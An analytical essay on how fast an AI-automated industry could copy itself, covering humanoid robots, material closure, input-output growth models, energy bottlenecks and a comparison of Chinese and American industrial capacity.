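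Some leading Chinese manufacturers deliberately keep people for work that varies. Even at the battery maker CATL, Rui has seen "overflow" workshops in which one line can make a range of products because workers can switch between them. The contract manufacturer who criticised large robots also said that the most profitable factories are not always the most automated. This matters for a physical takeoff because building a new industry would involve constant product changes, at least at first, and today's robots work best when the work doesn't vary.

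### Humanoids on trial

Humanoid robots are meant to fill these gaps, since they could in principle stand wherever a worker stands now. At a car factory in Liuzhou, Rui saw humanoids made by the Chinese company UBTech training on the workshop floor. UBTech sold more than 1,000 humanoids in 2025, and its revenue from them rose about 23-fold. The Liuzhou government paid for the centre that collects UBTech's training data and holds a stake in the company through its investment funds. Rui suspects that some of the money is circulating among the same parties. Sales figures are therefore weak evidence that the robots do useful work, and the ones Rui saw in the factory were training.

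The humanoids moved well. One company's robot learned a cartwheel from video with less than ten hours of computing, and the best models recovered when visitors pushed them. They were much worse at acting on their own and at handling objects. A cartwheel depends mostly on the robot's own joints and balance, but fitting a bearing also requires responding to a part that may stick, slip or tilt. Rui concludes that humanoids can't yet replace workers wholesale, but considers factories more promising than homes because owners can adapt a factory to the robot and measure what it saves.

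Ben Armstrong, who heads MIT's Industrial Performance Center, is more dismissive. In a comment to *The New York Times* that MIT News reproduces, he calls humanoids in car plants "a million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". Taken literally, the million-dollar figure is already out of date. Binder notes that Unitree sells a child-sized humanoid for around $13,500, and that Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for a full-sized one. But Armstrong's point still holds at lower prices, because if a factory does the same thing thousands of times a day, a chute or a fixed arm will usually do it more cheaply than a humanoid.

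Low speed may not be a major obstacle. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock in place of labor that costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. At half the human speed it would take 12 weeks and still be an excellent investment. But if someone has to stand beside the robot to correct its mistakes, it saves almost nothing at any speed. The best measure of progress towards automatic robot-making is therefore how much human help the robots need, whether they are humanoids or ordinary arms.

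### Why making 95% of the parts is not enough

Even if robots took over all the remaining human jobs at a company like FANUC, the company could not copy itself, because it would still buy chips, steel and other supplies from elsewhere. The theory of closure explains how much this matters.

Von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could copy itself even in principle. A common objection was that the machine would need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on for ever. His design avoids this because the machine copies its instructions into the new machine without having to describe them. He proved that this works in an idealised world, a grid of cells that can each be in one of 29 states. In that world, a pattern of cells can act as a general-purpose computer, build any other pattern from the available states and make a copy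 of itself.

Real factories also need a source of materials. The NASA summer study that designed the self-replicating lunar factory divided closure into three kinds, as Freitas and Gilbreath report. Matter closure means the system can obtain and shape all the material it needs, energy closure means it can power itself, and information closure means it can direct all the work. A lunar factory directed by operators on Earth would lack only information closure, which is the kind AI would most directly provide.

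To check whether a set of machines can make all its own parts, an engineer lists the parts, then the extra parts in the machines needed to make them, then the extra parts in the machines that make those machines, and so on. If the original design has N different parts and each part adds an average of m new ones to the list, the total is N(1 + m + m² + ...), which equals N/(1 − m) if m is less than 1 and is infinite otherwise. A design with 10,000 different parts would need 20,000 if m were 0.5 and 100,000 if m were 0.9. The list must end, because industry on Earth already makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Zachary wrote that the minimum size of a self-sufficient machine economy was unknown.

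Studies of space manufacturing from around 1980 concluded that factories could make 90% to 96% of what they needed for certain products. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as microchips, ball bearings and precision instruments. This would help a space programme by cutting the weight of its cargo by a factor of ten or more, but the remaining few per cent are a serious problem for exponential growth.

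A 100-ton factory that could copy itself in a year but made only 95% of its parts by weight would need 5 tons of vitamin parts, the ones it can't make, for each copy. Starting from one factory, if the number of factories doubles each year, so does the tonnage they must buy. In the seventh year the industry adds 64 factories and needs 320 tons. In the eighth it could add 128, but that would take 640 tons. If outside suppliers can deliver only 500 tons a year, the industry can add at most 100 factories that year and each year after, so growth is no longer exponential even though the factories work as well as before.

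Raising closure from 90% to 95% halves the vitamin parts in each copy, so the same suppliers can support twice as many new factories. An industry that doubles every year would use up that gain in one year, and going from 95% to 99% would add only a little over two more. Growth can continue at that rate only if the system makes everything itself or its suppliers grow as fast as it does. Those suppliers can be other automated factories, so the network as a whole must reach 100% closure, but no single company or country has to.

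Percentages by weight can also mislead, because a microchip is a negligible share of a robot's weight, but the robot can't move without it. Having a process for every part isn't enough either. The NASA team also asked whether the system could make enough of each part, and make them fast enough.

The last few per cent also required the most raw material in the team's calculations. With a list of 84 chemical elements based on what American industry used, a factory would have to process 2,984 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of useful output to reach full closure. A design restricted to 18 elements would need only 45 kilograms. In both cases, 14 kilograms or less was enough to reach 90%. The figures don't apply on Earth, where mines supply concentrated ores of elements that are very scarce in lunar soil, but they show how much a machine's design affects how easily an industry can copy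 it. A robot that used cheaper bearings or did without rare magnets might be heavier and less precise than today's, but still be the better choice for an industry trying to double.

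## Does the starting stock set the speed of the loop or only where it begins?

A self-copying industry grows at the rate sA − d, which doesn't depend on how many machines it starts with. By that formula, today's stock of robots would set the loop's starting point but not its speed. The main exception is that machines may become cheaper to make as industry gains experience, in which case a larger starting stock could also mean faster growth.

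### Two quick estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate the first doubling time in two ways. One divides the capital of US manufacturing, about $5.4 trillion, by its annual value added, about $2.6 trillion. (Their paper mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio.) Value added is what remains of a company's sales after it has paid for materials and services from other companies. If manufacturers could turn all of it into new plant and equipment, they would double their capital in about two years.

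This leaves out the mines, power stations and railways that would also have to double. On the other hand, many factories stand idle at night and could produce much more with the same equipment if robots staffed them.

The other estimate starts from how long a robot takes to earn back its price, which Davidson and Hadshar put at about five months. If the owner spends the earnings on a second robot, the number of robots doubles in that time. But the second robot also needs a factory to work in, and including that cost raises the estimate to one or two years.

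Payback times, including Binder's six weeks, can mislead because they value a robot's work at human wages, and robots would earn less once they were plentiful. They indicate how much the first owners would profit, but how fast the whole industry could copy itself depends more on what it has to build besides robots. In the first part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion*, robot manufacturing accounts for only 1.4% of output in an economy growing as fast as possible, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery.

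Davidson and Hadshar's summary gives about a year for the first doubling, while their appendix gives "a few years". An industry that doubles every year grows 32-fold in five years, while one that doubles every three years only about triples. Either doubling time would be much shorter than the roughly seven years that the stock of industrial robots last took to double.

### The maximum growth rate

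Binder's calculation covers the whole supply chain. It uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. It also uses data on how much equipment each industry has and how fast that equipment wears out. Binder uses these to compute the maximum growth rate, which is how fast an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output in the best proportions. Economists also call it the Von Neumann rate, after the mathematician who designed the self-copying machine.

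Suppose an economy has a single product, and making a dollar's worth of it uses up 50 cents' worth as materials, wears out 10 cents' worth of machines and requires 80 cents' worth of machines in total. That leaves 40 cents for new machines, so the stock of machines grows at 0.4/0.8, or 0.5 a year. With continuous compounding, the stock doubles in 0.69/0.5 years, or about 17 months.

With 398 industries, each of these numbers becomes a table. The condition becomes x = Ax + Dx + gBx, where x lists the output of every industry and g is the growth rate. Per unit of output, A gives the materials each industry uses up, D the equipment it wears out and B the equipment it needs. Binder solves for the highest g that all the industries can sustain together, and for the mix of industries that achieves it. Machinery's share of that mix is 16 times its share of today's American economy, and the share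 of primary metals is 11 times as large.

The results depend on how many hours the factories run and which costs the calculation includes. Each row of the table adds a cost to those in the rows above it. "Around the clock" still allows for maintenance and other realistic stoppages.

| | Growth rate a year, today's hours | Doubling time | Growth rate a year, around the clock | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
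| Free labour | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| With costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 1.4 years | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| With delays in construction and delivery | 0.45 | 1.5 years | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| With part of output going to consumption | 0.23 | 3.0 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

The popular figure of one doubling a year therefore applies to an economy that runs day and night and consumes nothing. Binder gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This is slightly faster than the last row because Binder leaves out some of the delays and resource costs. The rates also assume that machines can replace all labour and that technology does not otherwise improve.

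Robot and computing costs matter more than Binder's later essay suggests. Binder writes there that a tenfold increase in them "would not impact the growth rate significantly". But in the earlier calculation, robots that cost ten times as much and needed ten times as much computing would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 at today's hours. Growth would still be very fast by historical standards, but there would be fewer than five doublings in a decade instead of about eight.

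None of these rates depends on the starting stock, because doubling every industry in x doubles both sides of the equation. Binder finds similar rates in most of the 18 OECD countries compared in an appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*. That comparison uses only 45 broad industries, gives 0.54 instead of 0.61 for the United States, and leaves out China, which isn't an OECD member. Binder suspects that developing countries could grow faster, because their factories use more labour and less equipment, but could not find detailed enough data to check.

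### Why today's automation may be the wrong thing to copy

A country with highly automated factories might even have a slower loop if it kept building the same kind of factory. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder applies the free-labour calculation to American tables going back to 1947 and finds that the maximum growth rate has more than halved since then. Companies spent those decades replacing workers with machines. This raised output per worker, but it also slowed copying, because each unit of output now required more equipment.

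Binder compares a 1947 steel mill with 50 workers to a 2017 mill with five. The 2017 mill is better when wages are high. But if robots and computing could replace a worker at about 8% of the present wage, as Binder estimates, the 1947 design might be better because it needs less capital per ton of steel. Owners would still use the automated lines they already have, since those are paid for, but they might not want many more like them.

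The same part considers other ways to speed up the loop with existing technology. Factories without people would need no offices, canteens or driver's cabs, and AI managers could bring the performance of average plants closer to that of the best. Machines could also be cheaper and less durable. An economy that doubled every year would grow more than a billion-fold in 30 years, so it would gain little from making a machine last that long. With such changes combined, Binder's central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months.

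Binder calls these effects a grab bag, and some are much better founded than others. The assumption that offices and other facilities for people can be removed is fairly safe, and on its own it gives a rate of 0.88. The estimates for cheaper, shorter-lived machines rest on rough guesses about how far engineers could reduce cost and lifespan. The calculation also mixes production methods from different decades, although Binder allows this only for goods that are similar enough to compare.

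Construction time becomes a serious limit at such speeds. Suppose each unit of capital produces a units of new capital a year, which take τ years to enter service. The growth rate then satisfies g = a·e^(−gτ). If a is 0.8 and the delay is six months, g is about 0.59. Doubling a to 1.6 raises g only to 0.98, because factories spend a larger part of each doubling under construction. A country that could build and commission plants quickly would therefore have an advantage not reflected in its robot count.

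An engineer commenting on Binder's third part proposes to shorten the loop by making everything smaller. Most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, and the engineer calculates that an industry at a fifth of the normal size could double in about five weeks. The miniature factories would later build full-sized ones. The estimate is crude, and the engineer notes that ovens and electric motors don't scale this way. But if anything like it worked, today's large industrial arms would be of little use beyond building the first small machines.

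### A simple model of the start

The maximum growth rate describes an economy that already has the right mix of industries. To estimate how long an autonomous sector would take to become large, Binder also uses a much simpler model. In this model, the sector grows beside the existing economy, reinvests everything it makes, and receives a fixed share of the existing economy's output every year.

Let K be the capital of the autonomous sector, g its growth rate, Y the yearly output of the existing economy and i the share of Y that investors put into the sector. Its capital then grows according to

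dK/dt = gK + iY.

The first term is growth from the sector copying itself, and the second is growth from outside help. If the sector starts with nothing, its capital after t years is (iY/g)(e^(gt) − 1). Nearly all the growth comes from outside help early on, but later most of it comes from the sector's own output.

Total output has doubled when the autonomous sector produces as much as the existing economy. If k is the amount of capital behind each dollar of yearly output, this happens when K reaches kY. Solving for the time gives

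t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/i),

where ln is the natural logarithm. With g at 0.6 and k at 3, investing 13% of output doubles the total in 4.5 years, and investing only 0.1% doubles it in 12.5. These are close to the five and twelve years that Binder reports. The 13% is roughly the share of American output that now goes into buildings, equipment and housing, so Binder treats it as an upper limit.

A 130-fold cut in investment makes the wait less than three times as long, because the sector soon produces more capital itself than it gets from investors. Halving the investment adds about one doubling time to the wait, whatever the original amount was.

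The model probably overstates the wait a little. A sector that grows at 0.6 a year by reinvesting its output must produce at least 60 cents of output per dollar of capital, so it needs at most $1.67 of capital per dollar of output, not $3. Using the lower figure brings the doubling forward from 4.5 years to 3.6. But the model also leaves out construction delays and lets investors buy whatever they want immediately, which shortens the wait. Binder's more detailed sector-by-sector model puts the first doubling of electricity output at about four years.

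### What five million robots would add

Binder's simple model starts the autonomous sector at zero. Binder does not calculate the effect of an existing stock of robots, but it follows from the same equation. If the sector begins with capital worth K0, output doubles sooner by

(1/g) ln(1 + gK0/(iY)) years.

The capital-output ratio k has dropped out, so uncertainty about it doesn't affect the result.

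In January 2026 the International Federation of Robotics valued the world's industrial robot installations at a record $16.7 billion. The Daily Guardian's *Global industrial robot use doubles in a decade* reports that factories installed 542,076 robots in 2024. If the valuation refers to that year, the average robot cost about $31,000, and five million of them would cost about $155 billion new.

Suppose an economy with an output of $30 trillion a year, about the size of the American one, invests 13% of that output in its autonomous sector and can also use every industrial robot in the world. It invests $3.9 trillion a year, or $155 billion roughly every two weeks, so the robots bring the doubling forward by about two weeks. If new equipment took six months to enter service while the old robots could start at once, the gain would still be under three weeks. On the same basis, China's lead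 over the United States, roughly 1.9 million robots, would bring the doubling forward by less than a week.

The price of the arms leaves out the automation around them. Tripling it to include software, peripheral equipment and engineering, as The Robot Report's estimate suggests, gives about $465 billion. Multiplying it by ten, to $1.55 trillion, also allows for machine tools, presses and conveyors, and brings the doubling forward by about four months.

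These gains are much larger if investment is low. The table shows how much sooner output would double for each starting stock, again with g at 0.6 and k at 3.

| Share of output invested | Time to double with no starting stock | Gain from $155 billion of robots | Gain from $1.55 trillion of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 2 weeks | 4 months |
| 1% | 8.7 years | 5 months | 2.4 years |
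| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 2.4 years | 5.8 years |

A large installed base would matter most if governments and investors were slow to believe in the takeoff, or if a small group had to start it without much outside help. In a race between governments, or an investment boom like the one Binder expects, new equipment would soon outweigh what was already installed.

Changes to the speed of the loop have a much larger effect when investment is high. Running factories around the clock instead of at today's hours raises g from 0.56 to 0.79, which brings the first doubling forward by nearly a year. Binder's faster production methods would give a g of 1.5, and output would double in 2.4 years instead of 4.5. Unlike a larger starting stock, a higher g also shortens every later doubling.

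### What a value in dollars hides

The two-week figure assumes that investors can get robots as fast as they can pay for them. At their 2025 pace, the world's robot makers would need more than eight years to deliver another five million. If the autonomous sector could get only $16.7 billion of new equipment a year, the same as today's robot sales, the existing stock would bring the doubling forward by about three years in the simple model. That is an extreme case, since robot makers would expand and other factories would start making robots, but it shows that the existing robots save more time when industry is slower to make new ones.

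The simple model also treats all capital as interchangeable, so a dollar of office furniture counts as much as a dollar of gear-cutting machinery. A country's industrial base is worth more than its cost if it already includes the machines that make scarce parts, such as reducers (the precision gearboxes in a robot's joints), and less if the country has many robot arms but imports the gearboxes.

In other ways the dollar values overstate what the robots could contribute. The calculation prices them as new, although many are years old, and assumes they could start building capital goods immediately, without refitting. The robots are also already in use. A car factory that diverted its welding arms to the autonomous sector would make fewer cars, but the model assumes that the existing economy keeps producing as much as before.

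The rest of industry is a much larger potential starting stock than the robots. According to the appendix to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, American companies own about $27 trillion of productive equipment and structures, and the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry uses bring the total to about $34 trillion. The world's industrial robots would cost about 0.6% of the $27 trillion. If the autonomous sector could take over a tenth of the $27 trillion, the first doubling would come about seven months sooner at the 13% investment rate. But much of that capital is in shops and other buildings that would do little to help make machines.

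### If a larger industry also copies itself faster

So far we have assumed that each machine produces the same amount of new equipment however large the industry becomes. Experience curves suggest that this may be too pessimistic. An experience curve describes how a product's unit cost falls each time the total number ever made doubles. The cost falls because workers and engineers find faster methods, waste less material and improve the design.

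A self-copying industry would grow faster if its robots and factories took less equipment and material to make. If a robot and its share of the factory took half as much, the same factories could make twice as many in a year, and the growth rate would roughly double, leaving aside wear and construction delays. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the growth rate would double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

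This is a very wide range. One doubling would mean costs halve each time cumulative production doubles, while five would mean they fall by about 13%. A 20% fall would correspond to about three. As a rough illustration, suppose the industry takes a year to double in size the first time and the pace then increases in steps. It would grow 512-fold in just under two years at the fast end, a little over five years in the middle case and seven years at the slow end. Without any learning, it would take nine years.

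The fast case can't continue for long, because doubling times would soon be shorter than the time needed to pour a foundation. In the earlier example with a six-month construction delay, making capital twice as productive raised the growth rate by only about two-thirds. Learning might shorten construction too, but some steps, such as curing concrete, can't be hurried much.

The data behind experience curves are also weak evidence about self-copying machines. They mostly record prices and production over the same years, and both can change for other reasons. Research can cut costs and so raise sales, in which case the lower costs cause the increase in production. Prices also change with competition and the cost of materials. The data for robots are even harder to interpret because robots themselves have changed over the years.

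A more basic problem is that past learning saved a great deal of labour, which would already be cheap in an automated economy. Only savings in equipment, materials and energy would speed up the loop much. American manufacturers gained an enormous amount of practice between 1947 and 2017, but the maximum growth rate in Binder's tables fell by more than half. They may have been able to learn to save capital too, but labour was expensive and interest rates were fairly low, so they had more reason to save labour. AI engineers facing different prices might improve different things, but we can't infer how fast from any historical experience curve.

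If learning works this way, the starting stock would affect speed as well as timing. An industry with twice the relevant experience would grow about 15% faster at the slow end of Davidson and Hadshar's range, 26% faster in the middle case and twice as fast at the fast end. It is unclear how much of the experience from five million industrial arms would count. Makers of new kinds of robot could use what suppliers have learned about motors, bearings and controllers, but would have much less practice assembling the new machines.

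Early doublings of cumulative output are easy for a company with little experience. A company that has made 10,000 robots of a new type needs to make only 10,000 more to double its total, and nine doublings would take it past five million. If the cost per robot fell by 20% with each doubling, it would end up about 87% lower. A maker of conventional robot arms would have to produce millions of robots to cut its costs by another 20%. So a newcomer could catch up on cost fairly quickly if it could find the parts and buyers.

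Growth could also accelerate through research. Epoch AI explains that a larger economy produces more innovation, which raises productivity everywhere. Workers, capital and ideas could all grow with output in an economy with automated labour, and doubling all three would more than double output. Epoch AI considers accelerating growth a robust implication of one of the most compelling growth theories, but warns that other bottlenecks may have shaped today's growth. An early lead in this research would depend mainly on AI systems, computing and laboratories, and five million factory arms would contribute little to these.

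## Which parts of today's industry would hold back the first doubling?

Today's economies make many consumer goods and comparatively little machinery, so they would need time to shift to the mix that allows the fastest growth. The first doubling would therefore take longer than later ones, and its length would depend on the slowest industries to expand.

### A two-product economy

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s. They list what each industry needs from others. Aluminium smelting, for example, needs electricity, ore and machining, and aircraft production needs aluminium. In 1945, according to Binder, Leontief used the tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilise for a war with the Soviet Union.

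A hypothetical economy that makes only machines and electricity is enough to show why the first doubling is slow. Robots do all the work. Each machine in a factory builds one new machine a year and uses the electricity from one machine in a power plant, so it takes two machines to build one a year. If half of the new machines go to each industry, both industries grow at 0.5 a year and double about every 17 months. No other split can sustain faster growth, because extra factories would have no electricity and extra power plants would have no factories to supply.

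Now suppose this economy starts with 10 machines in the works and 200 in power plants. Households use nearly all the electricity, and their consumption stays the same. After t years, the works have W = 10e^(0.5t) machines and the power plants have 190 + W. The power plants double to 400 machines after 6.1 years. Their next doubling, to 800, takes only 2.1 years, because the works are already 21 times their original size when it begins.

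Starting with 20 machines instead of 10 in the industry that makes all the other machines would bring the first doubling forward by 1.3 years, even though the extra ten would add less than 5% to the economy's stock.

### How far the American economy is from the right mix

*The AI Industrial Explosion* does the same calculation for the United States, using tables for 2017, the latest available. The economy would have to look very different to reach the maximum growth rate of 0.56 a year at today's working hours, or 0.79 running around the clock.

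| Sector | Share of US output now | Share at the maximum growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | near zero | 1.4% |
| AI data centres | near zero | 0.5% |

The first six sectors make up about 10% of American output today and would have to make up about 62%. The exact shares are unreliable because they use today's prices, which would change a great deal along the way. The general conclusion that an economy growing this fast mostly makes buildings, machines and metal is much more reliable.

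The calculation would also miss the delay if one special machine were very slow to make. The data cover purchases for 398 industries, but each industry takes its figure for equipment per dollar of output from one of about 70 broader groups. All makers of machinery therefore look equally capital-intensive, whether they make gear-cutting machines or air conditioners.

### Machinery takes months, electricity takes years

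Binder also models the change from today's mix to the faster-growing one, grouping the American economy into 71 sectors. Each sector starts with its present plant and equipment, which limit its output. A planner decides how much of each sector's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. New capacity can come only from the output left after the sectors have supplied one another, replaced worn-out equipment and met household demand. Consumption and net exports stay at today's levels.

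The planner's final goal makes little difference to what gets built first. Economists call this the turnpike theorem, after the way a driver on a long journey detours to reach a motorway. A planner who wanted as many shoes as possible in 15 years would first build up machinery, metals and construction, and would switch to shoe factories only near the end.

In the model, machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities are the slowest to double of the sectors that growth depends on. Binder uses their output as the best single measure of the economy's size, because everything else needs energy.

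| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's working hours | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Around the clock | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

At today's hours, the first doubling takes 4.3 years, the second 1.9 and the third 1.5. By then the economy is growing at close to the model's maximum rate, which would double it every 1.3 years.

Machinery has the furthest to go, but it doubles quickly because it starts so small that a modest shift of investment is enough. Energy production takes longer because it is already a large part of the economy, which leaves less to redirect towards it, and because power plants need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output.

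More robots would hardly speed up the first doubling. When Binder makes all labour free, which amounts to giving the country as many robots and computers as it could use, energy output doubles after 4.1 years instead of 4.3, a saving of about two months. Running the existing plants around the clock would save almost two years. American construction sites operate for about 40 of the week's 168 hours and mines for about 46. Extra shifts of workers could fill some of the idle hours before robots were ready.

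The two-month figure depends partly on how the model represents robots. No statistics exist for a mass-market humanoid industry, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* models one as a mix of 40% machinery, 30% electronics, 20% motor vehicles and 10% electrical equipment, and assumes a price of $30,000 per robot. If robots need parts that are much harder to make than the average product of those industries, robots would hold back the first doubling more. But they would have to be far scarcer than the model assumes to hold it back as much as energy does.

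### The kind of power plant matters

Binder's transition model assumes that each industry keeps its current methods, and American power stations in 2017 mostly burned fuel. A country could double its electricity by burning more fuel, though the emissions would be enormous. *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that building enough capital for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves.

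Cleaner power would slow growth at first. At the prices expected for 2030, an economy running around the clock on solar panels with four hours of battery storage would have a maximum growth rate of 0.45 a year, compared with 0.50 for nuclear power and 0.79 for today's energy mix. Binder accepts that four hours of storage would not ensure a reliable supply, so the solar figure is probably too high.

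The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* compares industries by payback time. This is how long an industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including everything other industries contributed. Machine tool makers need about four weeks and steelmakers less than three. Electricity also needs about four weeks with present methods, but 19 months with solar panels, by far the longest in the table.

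Those are panels built to last 25 years. Binder calculates that a system of very light panels designed to last one year could generate as much energy as was used to make it in about ten days, even with 1,000 km of power lines. Some of the technology is not yet in mass production, though, so the first doubling would probably have to rely on the panels, turbines and reactors that today's factories can make. Factories for power equipment are therefore more valuable at the start than factories full of robot arms. But even with free energy, the maximum growth rate in this version of the model would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year. Machine tools and steel would then be the slowest sectors.

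### Building time and saving

Most factories take one to two years to build, but the figures so far are calculated as if new plants started work as soon as investors paid for them. The average component is delayed by about half the building time, because the last components arrive just before the plant opens. A one-year build therefore ties up the average component for about six months.

Binder's model also assumes at first that the economy invests everything it makes beyond today's consumption. If people consume some of the gains, the changeover takes longer. The next table shows how many years energy output takes to double when both effects are combined, in an economy that runs around the clock.

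| Largest share of output saved | No delay | Average delay of six months | Average delay of one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 2.4 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 2.6 | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 5.3 | 6.7 |

A six-month delay adds about a year and a half in each row, which shows how much time fast construction could save. *The AI Industrial Explosion* cites Tesla's Shanghai factory, built in 168 days, as an example of current best practice. Binder's fastest assumptions exclude permitting time.

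A higher savings rate speeds up the first doubling only up to a point. With a six-month delay, raising the rate from 30% to 50% brings the doubling forward by a year, but going from 50% to 70% saves only about two months. Beyond that, extra savings have no effect, because the industries that make capital goods can't expand any faster. This weakens MacAskill and Moorhouse's suggestion that authoritarian states could grow faster by reinvesting more. Such a state would gain an advantage over a country that saved 30%, but very little over one that saved 50%.

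### Scrapping what already exists

The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings, equipment and other fixed assets, much of which a fast-growing economy would not need. Binder tests whether the planner could speed up growth by taking some of these unneeded assets apart for reuse. In this version of the model, other industries can use the building and machinery from a disused car factory, but with some loss of value, since the building may not suit its new purpose.

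Reusing existing capital saves at most a few months, even when the planner recovers an unrealistically large share of its value. Most of that capital is used to make things that people still want, and living standards can't fall in the model. Much of the rest is housing, shops and hospitals, which are of little use as factories. Postponing purchases of cars, furniture and other durable goods hardly helps either, because these goods make up less than 2% of consumption in the model.

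Industrial robots are among the assets that the planner can reuse. If rearranging all American capital saves only a few months, the country's roughly 400,000 robot arms can't contribute much on their own. But a government at war might accept lower living standards, which would make the savings larger. It could also convert whole plants with their staff and suppliers in place, which a model of broad sectors doesn't represent well.

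### Would China start from a better position?

Binder found no reliable Chinese data but expects China's maximum growth rate to be somewhat higher than America's, because its factories need less equipment. The comparison of OECD countries in *The AI Industrial Explosion* fits this reasoning. Germany, despite its strength in machine building, has the lowest rate of the 18 countries, at 0.39 a year, because its industry uses a lot of capital for each euro of output and is therefore expensive to copy. The rate is 0.50 for Japan, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France.

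Bahal and Lenzo (2022) give some further support. They estimate that annual growth in the United States would have been almost 20% higher if its industries had bought from one another in the same pattern as China's. On a growth rate of 2%, that is a gain of only about 0.4 percentage points. They studied how shocks passed from one industry to the next during ordinary growth between 2000 and 2014, so their estimate doesn't measure how fast an automated economy could copy itself.

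The first doubling depends more on which industries a country already has than on the maximum growth rate, and countries differ much more in their existing industries.

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Machine tools made, 2025 | about €30 billion | probably under €8 billion |
| Machine tools bought, 2025 | €25.2 billion | €11.1 billion |
| Crude steel made, 2025 | 961 million tonnes | 82 million tonnes |
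| Electricity used, 2025 | about 10.4 trillion kWh | about 4.2 trillion kWh |
| Investment as a share of output | about 40% | about 20% |

**Machine tools.** The production figure for China comes from the German machine tool builders' association, VDW (2026), which says that China, Germany and Japan together make 58% of the world's machine tools. All About Industries' *China beats Germany in machine tool exports* gives China's share as 36.9%. These shares put Japan's output at a little under €8 billion. VDW's *German machine tool industry leveling off, China further dominating production* reports that US factories buy €11.1 billion of machine tools. If China, Germany and Japan are the largest producers, the United States makes less than Japan, so it must import at least €3 billion of what its factories buy.

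China makes more machine tools than it uses and could keep the ones it exports if it needed them. The United States imports some of its machine tools, and Binder's model assumes that existing trade continues. This clearly favors China, especially in a conflict. But the figures measure value in euros and don't show whether Chinese factories can make the most precise machines.

A country with spare steel mills could raise output without waiting for new ones. China makes nearly 12 times as much crude steel as the United States, and its output fell by 4% in 2025, according to American Machinist's *Global Steel Output Down for Fourth Straight Year* (2026). Chinese demand fell faster, by 6.9% to 831 million tonnes, according to the OECD's *Steel market and industry prospects*. The OECD (2026) expects the world's excess steel capacity, not all of it in China, to reach 745 million tonnes by 2028,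 about nine times what American mills produce in a year.

This 12-fold advantage matters less than it appears to, because metals are among the fastest sectors to double in Binder's model, even from America's small base. A surplus of steel would save China some building in the first year or so, but it would still have to wait for power plants.

China uses about two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, and its use grew by roughly 5% in 2025. That growth was 500 billion kWh, a pace that would add the equivalent of all American consumption in a little over eight years. Energy is the slowest sector in the model, so the ability to build power plants and grids quickly is probably China's most useful advantage. China also makes most of the world's solar panels, which would be important if the new power had to be clean.

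Even so, at 5% a year, China's power supply would take 14 years to double. China would have to add power several times faster than it does now to match the doubling times of 2.4 to 4.3 years in Binder's model. Its larger power system is also harder to double, because that would take another 10 trillion kWh a year, compared with 4 trillion in the United States.

China invests about twice as large a share of its output as the United States does. Its construction, steel and machinery industries are therefore larger relative to its consumer industries, which brings it closer to the mix needed for the first doubling. Much of this capacity served a housing boom that has ended, so some of it may be available to build factories and power stations.

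The United States has begun to shift in the same direction. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and are forecast to spend about twice that in 2026. That would be around 2.5% of American output. Much of this spending goes on chips, data centres and their power supply, which an AI-run industry would need, but it does less to expand machine tool production.

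These comparisons all favour China, but by Binder's figures, a better mix of industries could bring a country's first doubling forward by only about three years. At today's hours, an economy with a perfect mix would grow at the model's maximum rate and double in 1.3 years, three years sooner than the United States would with its present mix. China would gain only part of that, because it consumes more than half of what it produces and so its mix is far from perfect.

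China's power system also has the advantage of being larger. At the same growth rate, a power system two and a half times as large is about 1.7 years ahead. China's head start in heavy industry and power could therefore amount to a few years, whereas its lead in robots came to less than a week when investment was high.

### Could chips be a hidden bottleneck?

Some critics expect chips to hold back the first few doublings more than energy. Chip factories take years to build and adjust, and they depend on a small number of suppliers. More money may not make building and adjusting them much faster.

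Binder replies that chips are a small part of the capital that a growing economy needs, and that a country could make up for long lead times by building more factories at once. Most motors and sensors can use older types of chip, which are easier to make in larger numbers than the advanced chips that run AI systems. But the 71-sector model can't show whether chips would hold back growth, because it puts them in a broad electronics sector, where a shortage of one kind would not appear in the results. It also lets American electronics production grow from its present base, although the United States imports most of its advanced chips.

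In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder concedes that robots, vehicles and silicon chips have much longer supply chains than energy or bulk materials and could plausibly be more constraining. China starts ahead if power and metals are the limit, but its heavy industry would help much less if the limit is advanced chips, because export controls prevent China from buying the best chip-making machines.

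### Automation from the first day

The transition model starts at a point where robots are scarce, but the technology to replace every worker already exists and builders know how to put up automated factories. In a real takeoff, people and machines would probably work side by side at first, many early projects would go wrong, and investors would wait to see results. Binder even expects more people to move into factories during the early boom.

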